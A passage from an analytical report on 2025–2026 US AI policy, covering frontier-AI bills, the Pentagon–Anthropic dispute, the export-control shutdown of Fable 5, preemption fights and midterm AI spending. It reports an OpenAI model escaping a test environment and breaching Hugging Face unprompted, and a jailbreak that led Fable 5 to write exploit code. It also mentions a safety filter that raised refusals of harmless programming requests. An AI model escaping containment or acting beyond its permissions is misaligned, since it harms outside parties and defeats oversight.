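| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Loss of control and weaponization, among others | Testing before deployment | Energy | Not passed |
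| Defense authorization act for 2026 | Advanced AI, up to and including AGI | A Pentagon committee to study and plan | Defense | Law, but the Pentagon missed the deadline |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that can cause catastrophic harm | Keep the ability to shut systems down | Homeland Security | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Catastrophic risks, including self-improving AI | Evaluation by independent organizations | Commerce | Released in November |
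| MONITOR Act | Dangerous frontier models | Approval before release | Commerce | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act | Models that escape tests, attack other systems or improve themselves | Meet government standards and admit government evaluators | Commerce | Discussion draft |

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Trahan had added recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system trains a more powerful successor by itself, as a new category of catastrophic risk. The 2025 hearing had singled out this danger. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

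Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of what a Targeted News Service item called a "major AI safety package". The act would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Future of Life Institute had dropped developer licences, among other ideas, when it wrote to the Trump administration in 2025.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Their publication's main funder also pays for a lot of AI safety work, so they are sympathetic judges, but the draft does go further than the other two. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. The commerce secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model. Developers would be liable when a model takes unintended actions against outsiders, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face incident.

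CAISI could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a set level of human oversight. This would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, which is where Beall had told Moran the danger starts. CAISI has a $10 million budget and no permanent director, so this would be a very large power for the office, and the law would have little effect unless Congress also funded the staff to enforce it.

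The sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, used hardly any of the 2025 hearing's language to make their case. None of them mentions China in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs says there that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and she lists national security among the things at risk, after public safety and critical infrastructure. Maloy says that companies should show they have done their homework and that Utah should be free to set its own safeguards.

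This makes it hard to give the security framing much credit for the bill. The framing had helped bring loss of control before a committee that might otherwise have discussed only chips and espionage. But the sponsors of the strongest proposal cited incidents and expert warnings, and used an argument about corporate responsibility that advocates could have made in 2023.

Bipartisan support also remained thin. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill within days. Three months later, only one of the three main proposals, the SAFE AI Act, had support from both parties, and it had one Republican sponsor. Moran, writing for Transformer in December, urged Republicans to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

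The Future of Life Institute asked for more in a model bill by Hamza Chaudhry, which it published on 4 December. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026) would require independent testing before anyone used or deployed a dangerous system and would ban the most dangerous ones. The institute pointed out that no federal law yet required a risk evaluation before release.

Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Even a law passed quickly might come late. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in June 2027, those measures would start in December 2028. AI systems could be training their own successors by the summer of 2027, according to the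 earliest estimates that Hashim and colleagues reported.

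## Security powers used on AI companies in 2026

While members of Congress drafted bills, the Trump administration used security powers it already had. In 2026 it shut Anthropic out of military contracts and then effectively took the company's two most capable models off the market for 18 days. Safety advocates had long wanted officials to treat frontier models as a national security matter, and when officials did, their strongest measure was an unpublished letter to a single company.

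### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first case began as a contract dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. On 4 March the Pentagon notified Anthropic that it was a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026).

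Anthropic had defended one of its usage limits partly by arguing that frontier models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon treated the limits themselves as a national security risk, because a supplier that can refuse a use might do so in wartime.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation baseless and called it unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The vote was 2–1. The majority thought the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider continued use of Claude a security risk (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals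 court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

### Claude Mythos and the order of 2 June

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software first. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives.

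The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to one of its models. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials did not examine its release as closely.

Officials spent weeks negotiating a more general policy. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested an approval process like the Food and Drug Administration's for new medicines, and the White House chief of staff rebuked him on social media. The draft order was much milder and would have let companies choose whether to give security agencies access to a model up to 90 days before release.

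Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, with technology executives beside him, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had left his White House job in March, had phoned to object. Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and give China the lead, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump gave the same reason in public, saying that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

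The president signed a revised order on 2 June, mainly changing the 90 days to 30. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine those models before sharing them with other trusted partners, which officials can help choose. The Treasury would also lead a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. A separate clause bars using the order to justify mandatory licensing.

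CSIS doubted that much would change, because the main developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. The order brought the NSA's expertise and classified information into the work, but the tests that decide which models the order covers measure only cyber abilities. Biden's 2023 definition of dangerous AI had also included evasion of human control and help with biological weapons.

### The memorandum of 5 June

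Three days later, Trump replaced Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security with his own. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster, in pursuit of "a decisive and enduring AI advantage". It also requires their AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods and 90 days to plan for more computing power, including a test range.

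Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum and the June order as a turn toward caution. The privacy group EPIC took nearly the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which accused the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. Both views have support in the memorandum, which contains real testing requirements but leaves commanders and agency heads to ensure that their own organizations respect Americans' rights.

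The memorandum also reflects the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

This is hard to reconcile with the off-switch that the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep. The military could satisfy both by running its own copy of the model with its own switch, but then the engineers most likely to recognize misbehavior would be unable to stop it.

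### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to let any foreign national use either model, wherever that person was, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

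Lutnick gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Rasser (2026) wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the findings to Bessent, and that the letter arrived within about a day.

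Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that the flaws were minor and already known.

The available evidence favors Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could reproduce the exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. R Street, a free-market think tank, quoted an outside security researcher who had read the findings and said that Amazon's staff had asked what "normal defenders would ask".

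Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

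Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Safety advocates had wanted much of this from every developer, but the government got it from one company, through voluntary promises that partly continued existing work.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. It might score higher on ease of discovery, since it took little more than an ordinary request. An official who cared most about ease of discovery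 could reasonably have been more worried than Anthropic was, but would still have had to explain why weaker models that did the same thing could stay online.

### Was using a model an export?

Export law lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public rulemaking. Officials had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government first enforced export controls on access to an AI model in 2026.

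Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found a mismatch between the letter's legal basis and its reach. Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but his restrictions covered foreigners from every country, and he identified no military-intelligence use. He also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies.

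Even if the models were controlled technology, the government still had to show that an export had occurred. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner Fable's weights would probably count as an export. But a customer only sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

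The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable's answers, so access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. It could also argue that some answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but the second theory covers only dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the fact in dispute.

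Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that no statute authorized the letter. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### The Hugging Face incident and the July letter

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that it was OpenAI's leading internal model and that nobody had told it to do this. The fear about Fable was that people might misuse it, but in this case the model exceeded its limits by itself, with no attacker involved.

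The June order was poorly suited to such an incident. Its 30-day window comes shortly before a company shares a model with partners, and a model can escape during testing long before that.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organized a 30 July letter to Trump with 15 signatories. The signatories called the incident a "warning shot" and asked for a federal investigation, with independent auditors, into how the breach happened and whether OpenAI's safeguards and reporting were adequate (ARI, 2026). They wanted the findings to support further executive action on what companies disclose about models they use internally, how the government evaluates models before deployment, and who oversees the release of dangerous ones.

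The letter was tactful. The signatories thanked Trump for his "proactive work", credited OpenAI with reporting the incident diligently, and presented their requests as a way to build on the June order. They described threats to national security, banks and computer networks, and promised that safeguards would preserve American leadership. Public Citizen and Demand Progress Action, which campaign on many other consumer and political issues, signed alongside the Future of Life Institute, but the letter did not mention children, jobs or discrimination. The advocates' September letter to the Senate was broader and much blunter.

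The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, published *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* in May. In it, Mahmood (2026) wrote that releases of frontier models "are now national security events". He rejected "doomerism" and accused earlier policymakers of wanting to overregulate AI, but he also asked for independent government testing of frontier models and warned that AI agents could malfunction on a large scale as people gave them more important work.

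Mahmood's strategy had four parts: understanding AI inside the government, staying ahead, denying advanced AI to adversaries, and preparing for attacks that use it. He wanted tools to "potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, proposed similar sabotage, but as part of a system of deterrence that would restrain both countries. Mahmood instead wanted to widen the American lead and make adversaries prove that they were not using AI to threaten Americans. His paper shows that a conservative group could adopt many of the safety movement's warnings and still want a faster race.

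### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

The commitments were given deadlines in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

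The Future of Life Institute asked for outside audits in 2023, and the administration later endorsed them. But these companies choose their own auditors, and an intelligence director would not usually be consulted about discrimination or harm to children.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Whom it affects | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Supply chain designation | Anthropic | Yes, though the courts disagreed about its legality |
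| 2 June | Order on access before release | Frontier developers | No |
| 5 June | Memorandum on military and intelligence AI | Suppliers to those agencies | Through their contracts |
| 12 June | Export-control letter | Anthropic | Yes, for 18 days |
| 29 September | White House Accord | The companies that signed | No |

The measures aimed at frontier developers in general were voluntary. The two that directly forced a developer to do something applied only to Anthropic.

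### What moved the administration?

The timing suggests that the models prompted the order more than safety groups' arguments did. Officials began work on it after Anthropic announced Mythos, and it deals almost entirely with the kind of danger Mythos posed. Safety groups had been asking the administration for government testing since early 2025, and by April 2026 their arguments had changed much less than the models had.

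At least one advocate gave the same explanation. Klare reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who later signed the July letter, told the New York Times in February that the politics had shifted "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". Campaigners usually have reason to exaggerate their own influence, which makes his explanation more believable. But he gave it two months before the Mythos announcement, so Mythos cannot be the whole explanation.

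There is also some evidence that advocacy had an effect. In the week of the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter, organized by the conservative group Humans First, asking the president to require tests of powerful models. The Future of Life Institute then published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favored government testing before release and 87% wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, but other polls also found wide support for regulation.

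One person familiar with the decision dismissed the draft order as "just something doomers wanted", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The remark shows how an opponent saw the order, but not who persuaded officials to write it. The Humans First letter and Mahmood's paper both appeared after officials had been negotiating for weeks, so neither could have started the process. They may have helped to revive the order after Trump postponed it, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

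Anthropic was more directly involved, and says it worked closely with officials for ten weeks as they developed the order's approach. It had also announced that Mythos was dangerous and limited access to it, when it could have kept quiet or simply sold it. Officials therefore learned about the new capability partly from a company that had warned about AI risks for years, which makes it hard to separate the effects of AI capabilities from those of advocacy.

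Safety advocates had helped make testing a familiar remedy, and Mythos gave officials a reason to want it, but a few telephone calls from opponents had a more visible effect on the order's text than any safety group's campaign. CSIS interpreted the cut from 90 days to 30 as a compromise with people who shared the industry's worries about regulation.

### Secrecy and political use

The Fable shutdown was the kind of exceptional measure that securitization can lead to. The government did not publish its letter or explain its evidence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argued that officials might be limited to private, one-off directives that leave the public uninformed unless they were willing to consider broader rules.

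Even supporters of regulation objected. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called export control the "least answerable instrument" available. Its writer had backed "every serious attempt" at reviewable oversight. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks two days before the letter arrived.

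Several facts suggest political motives. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. A federal judge later found that one of the Pentagon's own actions against the company was retaliation.

Other facts weigh against this suspicion. The complaint came from Amazon, which had a good deal to lose from a shutdown because it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power. Officials also lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. The motive remains unproven, but the suspicion was hard to answer because officials published no reasons.

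Officials can fairly say that they sometimes need to act quickly and that publishing a jailbreak would help attackers. This justifies keeping the technique secret, but not the legal basis or the standard that a model has to meet. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, noted that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. If cooperation gives a company no protection against a sudden ban, other companies have less reason to cooperate.

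### A review agency set up by law

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition, wanted Congress to create an AI security review agency. It would examine frontier models for 30 days before release, and outside experts would check the results. If someone reported an urgent danger, the agency would have 72 hours to decide whether the claim was valid. It could order a temporary remedy, but would have to publish or at least write down its full reasons within 30 days. An order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

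The remedy would depend on the danger.

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Release with conditions, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

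Anthropic's account would put the Amazon finding in the top row of the scale, and Fable could have stayed online while engineers fixed it. Sacks described a problem that belonged in one of the bottom two rows. The scale alone would not have settled the dispute, but an agency would have had to test both claims by about 15 June and choose a row.

Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which he says has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost $84 million a year. To protect the agency from politicians and companies, he proposes fixed and staggered terms for its leaders, unclassified findings, several competing outside evaluators, and funding from Congress instead of industry fees.

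Anthropic's experience suggests that some of these protections would help more than others. Rasser relies partly on judicial review, but the two main rulings on the Pentagon's designations came more than five months after the Pentagon imposed them. A ruling that slow would have come too late to help against an 18-day shutdown. Automatic expiry would have been more useful because it does not require the company to win a lawsuit.

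Rasser's case for regulation also depends on competition with China, which is more often used as an argument against regulation. He argues that foreign customers will switch to cheaper Chinese models if Washington can cut off American ones without warning, so predictable rules would help American companies. But his agency would review models only for security, and no one there would be responsible for other harms. The June order also disclaimed the kind of mandatory 30-day review he proposes, and Sacks had objected even to a voluntary one.

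### The libertarian objection

Some critics would prefer no such agency. In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, complained that the plans for review by security agencies looked much like the Biden testing rules that Trump had condemned, and were arguably more intrusive.

In September, Matthew Petti went further in the libertarian magazine Reason, arguing that the safety movement was making AI less safe by pushing to keep it "in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly". He said that if the government banned uncontrolled research, the public would know less about what AI can do and would lose tools for defending itself. Petti thought that company leaders and their critics shared a nearly religious belief in superintelligence. As evidence of where this leads, he cited *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by safety researchers. In the happier one, the government puts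 all American AI laboratories under presidential control.

The events of June give this argument some support. The shutdown cut off all users, including people who used Fable to find and fix flaws in their own software. The new filter then made Fable refuse ordinary programming work more often. The June order also lets officials help choose which companies get early access to a powerful model, which could favor large and well-connected ones.

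But Petti treats AI companies and the groups that want to regulate them as one movement, although the two often disagree about secrecy and monopoly. The July letter asked companies to disclose more about their internal models, and the Future of Life Institute had also wanted tougher antitrust enforcement. Petti's warning about defenders applies best to models whose abilities are already widely available, as Fable's apparently were in the Amazon case. It applies less well to the unrestricted Mythos, which could find flaws that other tools had missed. Publishing such a model immediately would have helped defenders, but attackers would have received it the same day, before anyone had repaired the software.

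## The coalition against blocking state AI laws

Safety advocates won their clearest victory in Congress with little help from national security arguments. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Federal action that blocks or overrides state laws is called preemption. Congress had passed no rules for frontier AI companies, so state bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were the advocates' best hope of getting binding ones. But many who helped defeat the provision cared more about children, jobs or the power of technology companies than about frontier AI.

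### How the moratorium failed

Republicans put the moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's name for the 2025 budget bill, and few people noticed it until the House had passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said she would have voted against the bill if she had known the moratorium was in it, according to Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, realized the moratorium would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Seventeen Republican governors objected to losing their states' powers. Union leaders and left-wing Democrats also opposed the moratorium.

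Supporters of blocking state AI laws relied heavily on the race with China, as companies often did when they opposed regulation. The policy analyst Adam Thierer complained afterwards that a populist movement now threatened the effort to build computing capacity "to counter the China threat". Supporters also warned that companies would face a patchwork of state rules, an ordinary argument about business costs.

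The outcome depended largely on Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she agreed on a compromise two days before the vote with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. The compromise moratorium would have lasted five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of performers' likenesses. Blackburn reportedly also hoped that Cruz would advance her bill on children's online safety.

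That night the legal research group LawAI published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The youth-led group Encode, ARI and others had been campaigning against the moratorium, and advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. She abandoned the deal on Monday evening and backed an amendment to delete the moratorium. Cruz then endorsed the amendment, so the 99–1 vote makes the Senate look far more united than it had been a day earlier.

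Safety groups deserve some of the credit, because they organized much of the opposition and circulated the analysis. But Transformer judged the vote a victory for opponents of the technology industry more than for AI safety, and thought a moratorium covering only laws on extreme risks would probably have passed. Blackburn's behavior supports this, since she accepted the deal when she thought it exempted laws protecting children and performers. The governors' objection would also have applied to a narrower moratorium, though, so it might still have failed.

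### Preemption without a law

By November 2025, Republicans in Congress were looking for another way to pass preemption, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). That attempt failed within weeks, and Trump turned to an executive order. The table shows the main attempts and where each stood at the end of November 2026, based largely on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

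| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Senate removed it |
| Late 2025 | New language in Congress | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband money | In force, with no court ruling on state AI laws |
| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
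| June 2026 | House draft with three years of preemption | Became the FRONTIER Act, which would block fewer state laws |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | Proposed only |

EPIC argued at each step that neither the president nor the commission had the power to override state laws. No court had settled the question, but states still faced pressure. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, which dealt with discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

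The FRONTIER Act, as Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would have kept state protections for minors and laws that apply to businesses generally. This was close to the bargain Blackburn had briefly accepted, which also protected state laws on children but gave up much of what safety advocates wanted from the states.

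On 19 November, after the election, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep any more protective rules. Somebody would still have to decide which state rules were more protective. For example, if federal law required a broad audit every two years and a state required a narrower one every year, people could argue that either was stricter.

### Working with populist conservatives

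The moratorium fight brought safety advocates together with conservatives who distrusted Trump's allies in Silicon Valley. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit led by campaign strategist Brendan Steinhauser, helped connect them and ran advertisements for audiences on both the left and the right. Peyton Hornberger, its head of communications, told Woolf that people skeptical of AI worry about either immediate harms or long-term, existential ones.

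In September 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide told Congress that a chatbot had encouraged him. Steinhauser also described a religious objection, that God gave people a special place on Earth and no machine should supersede them. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon on the *War Room* podcast, called it blasphemous to try to create something greater than the human mind.

Some of these allies had different goals from safety advocates. A group of Christian ministers urged caution in a May 2025 letter to the White House, but wrote that they wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly", not slow down. Paxton wanted regulation in Texas to stay light.

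Humans First had more trouble combining the two sides. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that it grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, with early funding from Open Philanthropy, whose money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall, where Allen represented Trump's supporters and one organizer came from the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group. A month later it relaunched as a conservative organization under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organize the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer said the cross-party version "just wasn't going to work", because left and right use different language and operate differently.

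Some Trump allies accused the group of astroturfing, or disguising a campaign by wealthy interests as a popular movement. The publisher Jordan Schachtel called the group a new "wrapper" on an old product. Kremer replied that Humans First had separated from the center before she arrived and had taken no money from Moskovitz. She said he had not given to the center for several years either.

The group's origins are a good reason to ask who pays for it now, but they do not show that its supporters are insincere. Bannon opposed the moratorium almost a year before he signed the group's letter to Trump. Kremer said stories of chatbots manipulating children had drawn her in. The critics' objection to the word "grassroots" is stronger, since a safety organization started the project and conservatives took it over later.

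### Rival money in the midterms

Supporters of preemption put money into the 2026 elections through Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, the network described its purpose as making sure the United States leads the world in AI.

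Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The network's leaders said his legislation would "handcuff" the whole country's ability to lead. Public First, a rival network that wanted stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary, compared with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was hardly a defeat for the issue.

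The safety side was also well funded. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $27.9 million in spending by industry PACs and $44.4 million by safety and populist PACs. Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) noted that the company barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections. Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. This funding made it harder for safety advocates to present the contest as the public against AI companies.

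Curi (2026), in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*, found that the two large networks' television and digital advertisements largely avoided AI. But two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, attacked candidates for their records on AI or their ties to the industry. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI workers and teachers' unions, and Tomorrow Together was led partly by a former Kamala Harris campaign official.

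### Which messages moved voters?

Every candidate those two smaller groups opposed in the general election lost. Gage counts this as 11 wins out of 11, though one Republican, Jon Husted of Ohio, was on both groups' lists. She warns that most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's record is a better guide to what mattered because its network backed candidates from both parties over AI. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, so party seems to have mattered much more than AI money.

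The money also had little chance to change election results. Sledge found shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A PAC can build an impressive record by backing safe candidates, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) documented this practice in the cryptocurrency industry. The largest crypto network claimed winners in 86 of 93 races but won only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

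In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the Republican pollster Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both results can be right if the pollsters asked different questions. For example, a voter who cared most about prices and blamed a data center for a higher electricity bill could count toward the 56% but not the 1%.

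The best evidence of opposition comes from local ballot measures, where people voted on an issue rather than a candidate. Voters rejected the industry's position on data centers in 40 of 41 measures. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told a Newsweek panel that the results hardly differed between Democratic and Republican areas. But almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and voters were deciding about buildings that use local power and water, not whether an AI system might escape human control.

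Campaign advertising is weaker evidence because it shows only what candidates expected to work. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found messages about holding technology companies accountable in 136 races, compared with only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington, though some candidates mentioned children or AI's dangers. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and hoped to show that the message worked. It argued that campaigns would have tested their advertisements carefully before paying for them. This is probably true, but outsiders cannot examine those tests.

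In *blue? for november? groundbreaking!* (2026), the pollster Data for Progress credited the Democrats' victory to economic populism and listed data center developers among the campaign's villains. Its published figures show which messages voters had heard, but not which ones changed their minds. Chow argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that anger over data centers helped the Democrats, while Hashim, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), thought AI had decided few votes outside local contests. Hashim's view fits the evidence better, since people in Republican areas could vote against a data center without abandoning their party.

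None of this evidence compares how similar voters respond to a security message and to one about jobs or children. The Future of Life Institute's poll of Republican voters suggests that security arguments were not unpopular, but candidates talked more about bills and jobs. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, wanted to ban superintelligence but told voters that AI mattered because of its effect on jobs and affordability.

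### Leicht's warning about a broad coalition

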